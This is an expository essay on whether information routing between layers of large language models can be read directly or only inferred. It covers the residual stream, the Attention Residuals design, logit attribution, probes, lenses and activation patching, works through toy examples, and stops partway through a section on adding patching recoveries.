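# Whether the routing of information between layers of a large language model can be read directly or only inferred

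## What is routed between layers, and what observing it would mean

A large language model is a stack of dozens or hundreds of computing steps that process text from bottom to top. Each step produces a result that the steps above it can use. The routing of information between layers is which later steps use each result, and how much. In the ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the computation contains no separate record of this routing. Every step adds its result to one running total, so anyone who wants to know which earlier result a later step relied on has to work it out by experiment and calculation. A good part of the research in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute and how, has been on this problem.

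In March 2026, the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI described a design that replaces the running total with a weighted average (*Attention Residuals*, 2026). At every step, the model computes an explicit weight for each earlier result or group of results. Moonshot used the design in a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and released the trained model in full that July, according to the technical report *Kimi K3* (2026). Anyone with enough hardware can now print the weights, which look very much like what researchers had been inferring. In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) asked whether information flow between layers, which previously had to be inferred, can now be read.

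### The running sum

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up an embedding for each one, which is a vector (a long list of numbers). Two kinds of module then repeatedly update each token's vector. An attention module mixes in information from other tokens, in practice the earlier ones. A feed-forward module, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token's vector separately. In many recent models it is a mixture of experts (MoE), in which only a few of many parallel parts run for any one token. Each module is called a *sublayer*, and the two kinds alternate through the model. After the last sublayer, a final step converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

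The rule for changing the vector is short:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Here h(l) is the vector that enters sublayer number l, and f is whatever that sublayer computes from it. The sublayer leaves its input in place and adds to it. Write e for the embedding and o1, o2 and o3 for the outputs of the first three sublayers, and the rule unrolls like this:

```
h(1) = e
h(2) = e + o1
h(3) = e + o1 + o2
h(4) = e + o1 + o2 + o3
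```

The last line is the input to the fourth sublayer. It includes every earlier output with a coefficient of 1, and the coefficients are the same for every text and every sublayer. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this sum the *residual stream*, the name most researchers now use. They treated it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but carries information between all the sublayers.

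Most current models rescale the sum before a sublayer uses it, an arrangement called PreNorm. The rescaling favours no earlier output over another, but each output becomes a smaller share of the sum as the sum grows. *Attention Residuals* reports that the sum grows roughly in proportion to depth. The Kimi Team set out to solve this dilution, not to make the routing legible.

Equal coefficients don't imply equal use. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so, as Elhage and colleagues point out, sublayers can place information for different recipients in different subspaces (sets of directions within the vector). A later sublayer receives all of this information but doesn't use what lies in directions its input matrices ignore. They also saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads remove information by adding the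 negative of what an earlier sublayer added. So o1 stays in the formula for h(20) with a coefficient of 1 even if o7 has cancelled most of it.

The terms of the sum are also not independent. The second sublayer computed o2 from e + o1, and the third computed o3 from e + o1 + o2. The first sublayer can therefore affect the fourth in four ways: directly, through the second, through the third, or through the second and then the third. Each additional sublayer in between doubles the number of paths. In a stack of 54 sublayers, there are 2^52 paths from the first to the last, or about 4.5 quadrillion. Presumably almost all of them carry nothing of interest, but the sum doesn't show which ones do.

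The words "block" and "layer" change meaning from paper to paper. Elhage and colleagues use "residual block" for one attention layer followed by one MLP layer, and "transformer block" usually means the same pair. In work on Attention Residuals, a *block* is a larger group of consecutive sublayers whose outputs the model adds into a single vector. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another model with this design, uses both senses in one passage. Each of the model's blocks contains eight layers, counting attention and MoE modules separately, and so spans four Transformer blocks. The largest model in *Attention Residuals* has 27 Transformer blocks, which the Kimi Team counts as 54 layers and groups into 9 of the larger blocks. *Cross-block routing* refers to blocks in this larger sense. It describes which earlier parts of the network a later part draws on, and how much.

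### Depth and position

A transformer processes many tokens at once, and information also has to move between them. In a grid with a column for each token and a row for each sublayer, the residual stream carries information straight up a column, and only attention moves it sideways. Attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention module, take information from one token's residual stream and add it to another's, which Elhage and colleagues call their fundamental action.

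Routing between layers moves information across a model's depth. It is easy to confuse with self-attention because the new design, Attention Residuals, also uses attention weights computed with a softmax, a formula that turns a set of scores into positive numbers adding up to 1. Raschka explains in *attention residuals* that regular self-attention weights connect positions in the input, while Attention Residuals mixes earlier sublayer outputs for the same token across depth and leaves the regular attention module unchanged.

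A complete route normally involves both directions. Suppose a model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris". In an invented example of a route it might use, an MLP low in the stack adds something about the country's capital to the column of "France". Halfway up, an attention sublayer copies that into the column of "is", and an MLP near the top converts it into a higher probability for "Paris". A number for depth, taken at the top MLP, would show how strongly the attention sublayer's output contributed to its input, but not that the material came from "France". The ordinary attention pattern halfway up would identify "France", but not the sublayer that put the material there, because the vector in that column was already a mixture of everything below. Somebody tracing the route has to join both pieces at the right row.

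### What recording can settle

When a model's parameters are public, a researcher can run a text through it and save every vector that every sublayer receives or produces. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that AI researchers have access to every weight, every activation (an internal value computed during a run), the full architecture and the response to any input they try, while neuroscientists rarely get anything close. AI researchers can also replace an internal value with one from another run, which no one can do cleanly in a brain.

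Access to all of a network's weights and operations has not been enough to produce understanding. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that these give a complete description of a trained network in one sense, yet they knew nobody who felt they grasped how the processing works. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) argues that researchers who can record and control everything in a network, and still have no satisfying explanation, can't blame missing data.

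Everything in the model is observable, so the question "Can routing be observed?" is slightly misleading. People disagree about which of the observable or measurable quantities should be called routing, and there are at least three candidates.

### Weight, contribution and effect

A *source* is any earlier representation that a later sublayer can use: the token embedding, one sublayer's output, or the sum of a block's sublayer outputs. The *routing weight* is the number the architecture multiplies a source by when it forms the later sublayer's input. This weight is always 1 in an ordinary transformer, but with Attention Residuals the model computes it on every run, and it varies with the text and the sublayer.

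The *contribution* of a source is its routing weight times its vector. It depends on the vector's size and direction as well as the weight, so ranking sources by contribution can give a different order from ranking them by weight. A source with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 2 contributes a vector of length 1.2, while a source with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 30 contributes one of length 3. In an ordinary transformer, the contribution is the earlier sublayer's output, which differs for every text even though the weight is fixed. A researcher can record the contribution in either design.

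What counts as a source depends on the notation. Javadov writes the sources in his general formula as the states h(i), which in an ordinary transformer are running sums that contain everything below them, so a large weight on one would single out very little. The Kimi Team defines a source as the embedding or the output of a single sublayer, and a large weight on such an output singles out one module's work.

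The *causal effect* is how much the model's output changes when someone alters a source or a route. Altering a source changes what every later sublayer receives from it, whereas altering a route changes only what one later sublayer, or a chosen set of them, receives. Recording a run can't measure this effect alone, because the effect is the difference between that run and an altered one. It also depends on what replaces the original value (zeros, an average, or a value from another text), which texts are used, and whether the change is measured in the top answer or in its probability. Citing Heimersheim and Nanda, *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cautions that results from activation patching, which swaps in values from another run, are evidence of a causal contribution under a specified setup, not a complete explanation of the model's algorithm.

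A large contribution can have almost no causal effect if another route supplies the same information or a later sublayer cancels it, while a small one can change the output when two candidates are nearly tied.

Ordinary attention weights, which researchers have been able to inspect for years, offer a precedent. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that the weights can often be altered substantially without changing the model's predictions, and that importance measures based on gradients frequently disagree with those based on attention. Later work argued that attention can still explain something under suitable conditions and controls. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) treats the point as contested and reports both attention statistics and interventions. This precedent doesn't settle the case of weights over depth, which do a different job, but it is a good reason not to assume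 that a visible weight implies an effect.

*Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) measures routing weights and causal contributions separately. In the model it studies, sublayers receive outputs computed at a preceding token position, weighted over depth. Averaging these weights places the typical source 0.55 of the way up the stack. Equal weights would have given 0.70, because more sublayers can receive deep outputs in that design, so even this descriptive figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. To measure each block's causal contribution, the study keeps only that block's terms in the feedback and tests how well the model then predicts held-out text.

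### Reading, inferring and testing

Researchers usually establish a route in an ordinary transformer by *triangulation*, which means inferring it from the agreement of several methods. They might train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the model's activations, and find that the property first becomes detectable after a certain sublayer. Patching that sublayer's output might then change the answer. An attribution method, which calculates each part's share of the credit for the answer, might also rank that sublayer highly. Any one of these results could be explained without the route, but all three together are harder to explain that way.

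Several methods are needed because an explanation that fits perfectly may not be the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports cases in which more than one circuit (a subset of a network's parts thought to produce its behaviour) reproduced the network's behaviour with zero error, and in which a single circuit had more than one valid interpretation. A researcher who stopped at the first perfect match would not have known about the others.

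There is a serious case that Attention Residuals makes routing readable. The routing weight is the exact number the model multiplies by for each token and each sublayer, so nobody has to choose a replacement value or trust a gradient to get it. Ordinary attention patterns, though contested, have been useful to interpretability researchers for much the same reason. The Kimi Team also leans this way. Their heatmaps of average weights show each sublayer putting most weight on recent sources, and they take this to mean that locality "remains the primary information pathway", with the scattered exceptions as learned skip connections.

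People who hold that routing can still only be inferred can accept those numbers. They object that a weight gives the proportion in which a source enters, but not what the source contains or what happens to it afterwards. A weight on an earlier word at least points to something a person can read, whereas a weight on the output of sublayer 18 points to a vector of several thousand numbers that somebody still has to interpret. When the source is a whole block, it still contains the old unweighted sum. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) fits this view. It describes the field's focus moving, as tools improve, from what researchers can observe inside a model to how those observations support an explanation.

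Javadov takes an intermediate position. He blocked the visible routes in experiments and found that the most heavily weighted were not always the most important, so he would treat summaries of the weights as hypotheses to be tested by causal interventions. This may not be a third answer, since anyone who needs an intervention before believing in a route is still inferring it. But the inference starts from a much shorter list of possible routes. In the Kimi Team's largest test model, each sublayer has at most ten possible sources, and the model computes a weight for each.

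## What can be read from an ordinary transformer without changing it

The routing in an ordinary transformer has arguably always been observable. A researcher who records a run has every term of the residual stream's sum, and can calculate how much of a later sublayer's input came from an earlier one using only multiplication and addition, without experimenting on the model.

### Splitting the sum

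Leaving normalization aside, the twentieth sublayer begins by multiplying its input, h(20), by a matrix, W. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding:

```
W h(20) = W e + W o1 + W o2 + ... + W o19
```

Each term on the right is exactly what one source contributes to an MLP's neurons, or to the vectors an attention head uses to compute where to attend. In a recorded run, these contributions still add up after normalization, because it divides the whole sum by a single number, which the researcher has also saved, and so scales every term by the same factor.

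Elhage and colleagues also showed how to do the calculation from the weights alone, without any text. An earlier sublayer ends by multiplying by an output matrix, and a later one begins by multiplying by an input matrix. The product of these matrices is a set of *virtual weights* that connect the two sublayers directly, however many others lie between them. Suppose an earlier neuron adds some multiple of (2, 1, 0) to the stream, and a later neuron has input weights (1, −2, 5). The virtual weight between them is 2×1 + 1×(−2) + 0×5 = 0, so the first neuron has no direct influence on the second for any text, even though both use the first two dimensions.

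"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" condensed the virtual weights between a pair of attention heads into one score. The score is the size of the matrix product relative to the sizes of the matrices in it, minus the typical value of that ratio for random matrices. In a small two-layer model, the scores revealed the connection between a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and the *induction heads* that depend on it. Induction heads attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy it. The researchers later found a bug in their matrix software, and the corrected scores showed that two of the induction heads also relied on another earlier head.

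The same arithmetic works at the output. A model's final step multiplies the last vector by the *unembedding* matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. *Direct logit attribution* applies the unembedding matrix to each term of the sum separately, to find how much each source adds to each logit. Take an invented model with three sublayers and two dimensions, in which the logit of "Lyon" is simply the first number in the vector and the logit of "Paris" is the second:

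| Source | Vector | Logit of "Lyon" | Logit of "Paris" | Lead of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sublayer 1 | (1, −2) | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Sublayer 2 | (0, 8) | 0 | 8 | +8 |
| Sublayer 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | +2 |
| Sum | (1, 7) | 1 | 7 | +6 |

"Paris" wins by 6, mostly because of the second sublayer, while the first pulls the other way.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, split a real prediction exactly into contributions from separate paths. They trained a one-layer transformer without normalization, which completed "ACETYLCHOLIN" with a final "E". The direct path from the current token added most to the logit of "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". No path ranked "E" first, but it was the only continuation that scored fairly highly on all three.

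### Where the shares stop measuring effects

These shares describe the run that took place. They are a less reliable measure of the difference a sublayer made, because normalization divides by a number that depends on the whole sum.

In the example, a common form of normalization divides (1, 7) by its root mean square, 5. The lead of "Paris" becomes 6/5 = 1.2, and the second sublayer's share of that lead becomes 8/5 = 1.6. If that sublayer's output is removed and the other three terms stay the same, the sum is (1, −1), its root mean square is 1, and "Lyon" leads by 2. Removing the output therefore changes the lead by 3.2, twice the sublayer's share.

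*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared direct logit attribution for every attention head in a model with the head's direct effect, which is the change in the output that doesn't pass through later components. On average, the attributions differed from the direct effect by 49.07%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 66%. The error was 0.00% in a version of the model fine-tuned to work without normalization, but getting that result required changing the model.

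Elhage and colleagues treat the divisor as a variable reweighting of all the paths through one normalization step. They note that this makes it hard to compare paths through different sets of layers.

MLPs cause a different difficulty. Their neurons apply a nonlinear function, so the exact shares of a neuron's input don't carry over to its output. Suppose a neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 3, or 0 if it doesn't, and two sources supply 2 each. The input is 4 and the output is 1. Removing either source reduces the output to 0, so the two effects add up to 2, twice the actual output. MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues left them out of the small models they analyzed. They called this a major weakness of their work.

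Large contributions can also cancel. Turner and colleagues fitted a wider substitute for the MLP in their model, with units, called features, that are easier to interpret. One feature responds to line breaks in computer code. A token's position in the text has little net effect on this feature, although the feature's largest positive virtual weights come from token positions, and reading only these direct weights would make position look like the top cause. Position reaches the feature both directly and through attention, and the input from one path falls almost exactly as the other rises (the fitted slope is −0.993), so their sum stays roughly constant.

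The number of routes between two layers is also a difficulty, because it doubles with each additional sublayer between them. Even a one-layer model is a lot to read. Turner and colleagues' model grows from 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million when it is written out as virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. The largest weight from the token "IN" to the logits raises the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths usually outweigh it, and in the rare cases where it has any effect, it makes the prediction worse. The weight seems to exist only because of interference between the many connections that the model packs into a 256-dimensional stream.

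Large weights are sometimes informative. In the same model, the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text favour the characters one would expect, and they do improve the model's predictions. But nobody can tell from the weights alone whether a large one is misleading. Turner and colleagues had to estimate how much each weight changed the output over about 537 million tokens of text. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by only about 0.01, compared with a loss of about 3.33 at the end of training, but still left around 100 million weights for a single layer.

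### An exact linear copy of one prediction

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, dealt with the nonlinear operations by limiting the result to one text at a time. He observed that each operation in many current models has the form A(x)·x, where the factor A(x) depends on the input x. The activation function Swish, for instance, is x multiplied by sigmoid(x), a number between 0 and 1. At x = 2, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Freezing the factor at 0.88 gives the linear function 0.88x, which has exactly the same output at x = 2.

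Golden froze the attention patterns, the normalization divisors and the MLP gates in the same way, at the values they took during the run. The path from the embeddings x1 to xk of the input tokens to the model's final vector y then reduces to one matrix per token:

```
y = J1 x1 + J2 x2 + ... + Jk xk
```

For Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, the result matched the model's own output with a relative error below 10^-13, close to the limit of double-precision arithmetic. Computing the matrices for an eight-token text took about 20 seconds for the largest model. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), also covered a compressed Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Multiplying the input by an ordinary derivative doesn't reproduce the output in this way. The slope of Swish at x = 2 is 1.09, and 1.09 × 2 gives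 2.18, while the function's actual value is 1.76.

This is about as close as anyone has come to a complete reading of an unmodified modern transformer, but the frozen factors apply to only one input. At x = −2, the frozen function gives −1.76, while the real one gives −0.24. A different text changes every attention pattern, divisor and gate, so the matrices have to be computed again. Golden reports that they become extremely different even a short distance from the original embeddings, though he considers these short distances less important because real texts use only a fixed set of embeddings. That's fair, but a claim about a route normally covers a family of texts, and the copy for "The capital of France is" implies nothing about "The capital of Italy is".

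The tiny error is also weaker evidence than it looks. Infinitely many matrices turn one given vector into another, so a perfect match at a single point can't show that a decomposition is the right one. The reason to favor Golden's is that it follows the model's own operations. He also ran a small test of whether the matrices carry meaning beyond the text they were computed from. He computed them for "The Golden Gate" and applied them to unrelated prompts in three models. The continuations mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in one case as a Broadway show. He calls these pilot results.

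Freezing attention patterns also hides some routes. Induction heads rely on a first-layer head that changes where they attend. A method that takes the attention pattern as given can trace what an induction head copied, but it misses the earlier head's contribution to the pattern.

### Probes and control tasks

Probing examines what a vector contains rather than where it came from. The researcher picks a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, and labels a set of texts with it. They run the model, save the vector for each word at one depth, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the vector. They then test the classifier on new texts. Repeating this at every depth gives a curve of accuracy. A rise in the curve shows where the classifier gets better at predicting the property, which is not necessarily where the model works it out.

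However, a probe can reach high accuracy either because the vector represents the property or because the probe has learned the task from other information in the vector, such as which word it stands for. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) separates these explanations with a control task, in which each distinct word is randomly given one of 45 grammatical tags and keeps it wherever the word appears. Because the tags are random, a probe can only memorize them word by word. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

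A linear probe on ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, identified the real tags with 97.2% accuracy and the random ones with 71.2%, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer had nearly the same accuracy on the real tags, 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Judged only by their accuracy on the real tags, the two probes would have seemed equally informative.

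*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, says that when a probe has low selectivity, nobody can tell whether it used relevant structure or spurious features. This is debatable. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested another probing method that scored 74.48% on random tags, although the paper's other experiments suggested that it was the more selective method. The paper explains the score by arguing that the control wrongly assumes a model's vectors can't encode the information needed for random labels. If a vector preserves the word's identity, a random label for each word isn't hard to recover.

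The choice of measure matters for routing in particular, because it can change which layer appears to represent parts of speech better. In ELMo, the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on the real tags than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's advantage in accuracy may come from easier access to the word's identity.

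Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) applied probes to step-by-step reasoning in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B work through questions from 25 tasks, and saved the vector for every generated token at three late depths. They labeled each vector using activation patching, inserting it into a run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately and checking whether the answer was now correct. On average, 17% of vectors led to a correct answer for Llama and 28% for Qwen. They then trained a linear probe for each task to predict the label from the vector alone, and tested it on new questions.

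The measure of success was the chance that the probe ranks a random passing vector above a random failing one, so 0.5 means guessing. The averages were 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. On a multistep arithmetic task, where Llama answered only 0.4% of questions correctly without intermediate steps, the probe still reached 0.88. Probes also beat chance on tasks other than their own in 587 of 600 pairings for each model.

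Some of the passing vectors presumably come from moments when the model was about to write the answer anyway, and a probe at such late depths may detect little more than that. The study's weakest probe result was 0.52, barely better than guessing, for Qwen on a task about causal judgement. Yet when Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the passing and failing vectors separately for each question and used the difference to steer the model, accuracy on that task rose from 56% to 86%. The 86% overstates how well the method works, because they had picked the vectors for producing the right answer. But the two groups clearly differed in some way that the linear probe had missed, so a failed probe doesn't show that information is absent.

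### Decoding intermediate states into words

Lenses decode a vector directly into vocabulary, without needing labels. The *logit lens*, introduced by a LessWrong user called nostalgebraist, applies the model's unembedding matrix to the running sum partway through the model, as if the model ended there. It gives the cumulative total of the terms that direct logit attribution separates. In the invented example, the lead of "Paris" over "Lyon" is −1 after the embedding and then −4, +4 and +6 after the three sublayers, so the decoded answer changes from "Lyon" to "Paris" at the second sublayer. Elhage and colleagues preferred to split the sum because they didn't consider the running total the fundamental object to study.

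The logit lens often gives nonsense at early depths, where vectors may not yet be in a form that suits the unembedding matrix. The *tuned lens* adds a correction at each depth, consisting of a matrix and an offset trained to make the decoded probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. This makes early states easier to read, but it also makes the lens a kind of probe, because the correction can draw on anything that correlates with the final answer, including information that no later sublayer uses.

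A third kind of decoding uses Golden's matrices. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Qwen 3 14B continued with "only", he took the matrices for each layer's output and decoded their strongest directions into words. The early layers gave unintelligible fragments. By layer 25, words about bridges, highways and exits were clear, and "only" became prominent later. This shows when the prediction becomes readable for this one sentence, but not which sublayers produced it.

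In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), it measures an activation's causal effect on later outputs, averaged over many contexts, to find the concepts the model is ready to put into words. The lens therefore decodes an activation by its effects rather than by what it resembles, but the average may not describe the route information takes in any one context.

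### From decodable to used

A probe may use any direction in a vector, including those that every later sublayer ignores, so it can decode information that has no effect on later computation. Information can also reach a later sublayer but be outweighed there by stronger signals. Mehrafarin and Konstas build on an earlier experiment with arithmetic problems, which took vectors from chains of reasoning that ended in a wrong answer and inserted them into a direct run. Some of these vectors produced the right answer, so the model had the information in some usable form even though its own reasoning ended in the wrong one.

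The depth at which a probe first succeeds is a poor guide to the route the information took. A probe that succeeds at sublayer 30 may be detecting the output of sublayer 5, which is still in the sum. If a linear probe first succeeds at sublayer 12, that sublayer may only have put existing information into a form that a linear classifier can detect, and a more flexible probe might have succeeded earlier. Attention may also have brought the information in from another token's column, where a different sublayer produced it. The depth of first success also doesn't show which later sublayers use the information.

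One improvement is to probe what each layer adds. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, subtracted the vector entering a layer from the vector leaving it and trained probes on the difference. The task was to recognize abstract patterns such as ABBA, which could appear as "cat dog dog cat" or "oil pig pig oil". They trained each probe on one set of words and tested it on entirely different words, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing them. The pattern was easiest to recover from what the middle layers added, where the identity of the visible word became harder to recover. Probing the difference rules out information that a layer only passed along, but a layer can still restate what an earlier one had worked out. Zhang and colleagues then removed components to test whether later computation depended on them.

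A small extension of the Paris example shows why they needed to. The vectors now have a third dimension that neither logit uses, and the first sublayer writes a number there that stands for France. The second sublayer reads that number and adds 8 to "Paris". A probe for the country succeeds after the first sublayer, "Lyon" leads in the logit lens until the second sublayer, and the first sublayer counts against "Paris" in direct logit attribution. All three readings are correct, but they would be exactly the same if the second sublayer had instead got the country from another token through attention and would have added the 8 without the number in the third dimension. Distinguishing the two cases requires changing that number and running the model again.

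## Testing routes by activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it had when the same model processed another text. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a contrasting prompt with a different answer. A third run repeats the contrasting prompt with one activation replaced by its saved value, and the model recomputes everything that depends on it. If the answer shifts towards the clean one, the saved value carried information that can change the answer.

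### One patch, step by step

In the invented model, we can use "The capital of France is" as the clean prompt. A good contrasting prompt has the same number of tokens and differs in one respect. "The capital of Gaul is" works, since a historian might answer "Lyon". Suppose that for this prompt the first sublayer doesn't write the number for France, the second adds nothing to "Paris", and all other values stay the same. "Paris" led by 6 in the clean run, but now "Lyon" leads by 2.

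The researcher copies the first sublayer's output from the France run into the Gaul run. If the second sublayer relies on the number in the third dimension, it adds 8 again and "Paris" leads by 6. If it instead gets the country from another token through attention, that token still represents Gaul, so "Lyon" keeps its lead.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the result as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

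```
recovery = (patched lead − contrasting lead) / (clean lead − contrasting lead)
```

If a lead for "Paris" counts as positive, the recovery is (6 + 2)/(6 + 2) = 1 in the first case and (−2 + 2)/(6 + 2) = 0 in the second. If 5 of the second sublayer's 8 points came from the number and the other 3 from attention, the patched lead would be 3 and the recovery 5/8 = 0.625. The recovery can also exceed 1 or fall below 0.

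The same experiment works in reverse, by inserting a value from the contrasting run into the clean one, but the two directions can give different results. Suppose two sublayers both supply the country and a later one needs only one of them. Restoring either one gives full recovery, while corrupting only one does no damage. If the later sublayer needs both, restoring only one recovers nothing, and corrupting only one ruins the answer. Restoration therefore tests whether a value is sufficient in an otherwise corrupted run, and corruption tests whether it is necessary in an otherwise clean one.

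How much the researcher replaces also matters. Patching a column's whole residual stream at some depth inserts everything the sublayers below have added to it. A successful patch shows that the information has reached that column by that depth, but not which sublayer put it there.

### Causal mediation and causal tracing

Patching came to language models from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), Vig and colleagues treated a model's internal components as the intermediate variables and found components involved in gender bias.

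In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) used a version of activation patching called causal tracing to study how a model recalls facts. According to Zhang and Nanda, the method adds random noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower" and then restores the clean activations of several neighbouring MLPs at once. The probability of the right answer recovered most when the restored MLPs were in the early-to-middle layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that the model recalls a fact in its middle MLPs while it processes the last token of the subject.

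Activation patching tests a place in the network. Every sublayer above that place receives the patched output, so the experiment doesn't show which of them used it.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) developed *path patching* in *Interpretability in the Wild* to isolate one connection at a time. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives the correct name (here "Mary") a higher logit than the repeated name ("John") in 99.3% of such sentences, and the difference averages 3.56. For contrast, they used sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names.

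To test the connection from one head (the sender) to another (the receiver), they proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model on the original and the contrasting sentence, and save every head's output.
2. Run the original again with the sender's output from the contrasting sentence, but hold all other heads at their original outputs. Save the input that the receiver would now get.
3. Run the original once more, give the receiver that saved input, and let everything above it run normally.

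The drop in the lead of "Mary" measures how much this one connection matters. Patching the sender as a node would also have changed what every other later head received. Wang and colleagues recomputed the MLPs in step 2, so a "direct" path in their sense may run through several MLPs. A researcher who wants the direct link between two sublayers also has to hold the MLPs constant.

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences. They therefore worked backwards from the output, looking at each stage only for heads that fed the ones they had already found. Gradient approximations to patching avoid much of this computation. The main route Wang and colleagues found is below, with layers and heads numbered from zero.

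| Heads (layer.head) | Attention | Function |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, 4.11 | From each token to the one before | Record the first "John" in the column of the next token |
| 0.1, 3.0 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat |
| 5.5, 6.9 | From the second "John" to the token after the first | Signal the same thing, using what 2.2 and 4.11 recorded |
| 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | From the last token to the second "John" | Steer the next group away from "John" |
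| 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | From the last token to "Mary" | Copy the name to the output |

The full circuit has 26 heads, including some that lower the correct answer's score. When Wang and colleagues replaced all other heads with their average activations, the circuit kept 87% of the correct answer's lead. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. An extra sentence about Mary raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while the rate with an extra sentence about John was 0.4%.

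That is good evidence for the route, but the circuit isn't complete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and some sets left the two up to 3.09 logits apart. The full model evidently had ways of doing the task that the circuit lacked.

### Blocking movement between positions

*Attention knockout* tests the part of a route that runs between token positions. The researcher sets the attention scores between chosen tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, usually in several consecutive layers, so the resulting attention weights are zero. If the model's behaviour changes, that behaviour depended on information moving between those tokens in those layers.

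*Deneb-Vritra* combines knockout with patching in a 28-layer model that chooses among answer options. Each option has a name, a description and a marker token, from which the model computes the option's score. The experimenters moved each name onto another option's description. On a sample of 320 questions, a fine-tuned version of the model still chose the option with the correct name 66.9% of the time, despite its wrong description. Blocking attention from the markers to their own names in layers 14 to 17 reduced this to 16.2%. With the names in their original places, the same block lowered accuracy only from 90.3% to 90.0%.

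Patching the residual stream located the handover at about the same depth. On the questions used to choose which components to study, copying the marker tokens' states from the original run into the swapped one gave a recovery of 0.41 after layer 15 and 0.90 after layer 16. For the name tokens, recovery fell from 0.90 after layer 15 to 0.56 after layer 16 and 0.17 after layer 20. By then most of the necessary information had already moved from the names to the markers, so restoring the names' states had little effect. The experimenters had predicted that the handover would happen in the first third of the network. They could score twelve of the predictions they wrote down in advance, and nine of those failed, which is a good reason to run such tests. Their evidence is limited to one architecture and synthetic questions.

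They also compared the attention weights with the effects of the interventions. Across windows of four layers, the weight on an option's own name correlated with the effect of blocking it (rank correlation 0.73). Across individual heads, the weight had almost no correlation with the effect of removing the head (0.01). The weights therefore gave a rough indication of which layers the route passed through, but not of which heads it depended on.

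Knocking out a head's attention to one token also raises its weights on the others, because softmax weights must add up to 1. If a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first raises the others to 0.6 and 0.4. Masking a routing weight before the softmax in Attention Residuals would have the same effect. In *Deneb-Vritra*, blocking the markers' attention to the question, the text or the other options changed the rate by less than 6 points in any four-layer window, so the reweighting alone is unlikely to explain the main result.

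### When recoveries can be added

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, treat recovery scores as shares of a whole to account for all the information at one point in a network. They trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol in each group shows the value of a cause, and the other two are its effects, which match it with a fixed probability between 0.7 and 0.9. A model that has seen only the effects has to infer the cause from them.

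Each model has two attention sublayers. Mohammadpour and Franke took the output of one of them at the last token of a "donor" text and inserted it into a "base" text that implied different evidence about the cause. They treated all the logits as one vector and measured how far the patch moved it towards the donor's:

```
R = (patched − base)·(donor − base) / (donor − base)·(donor − base)
```

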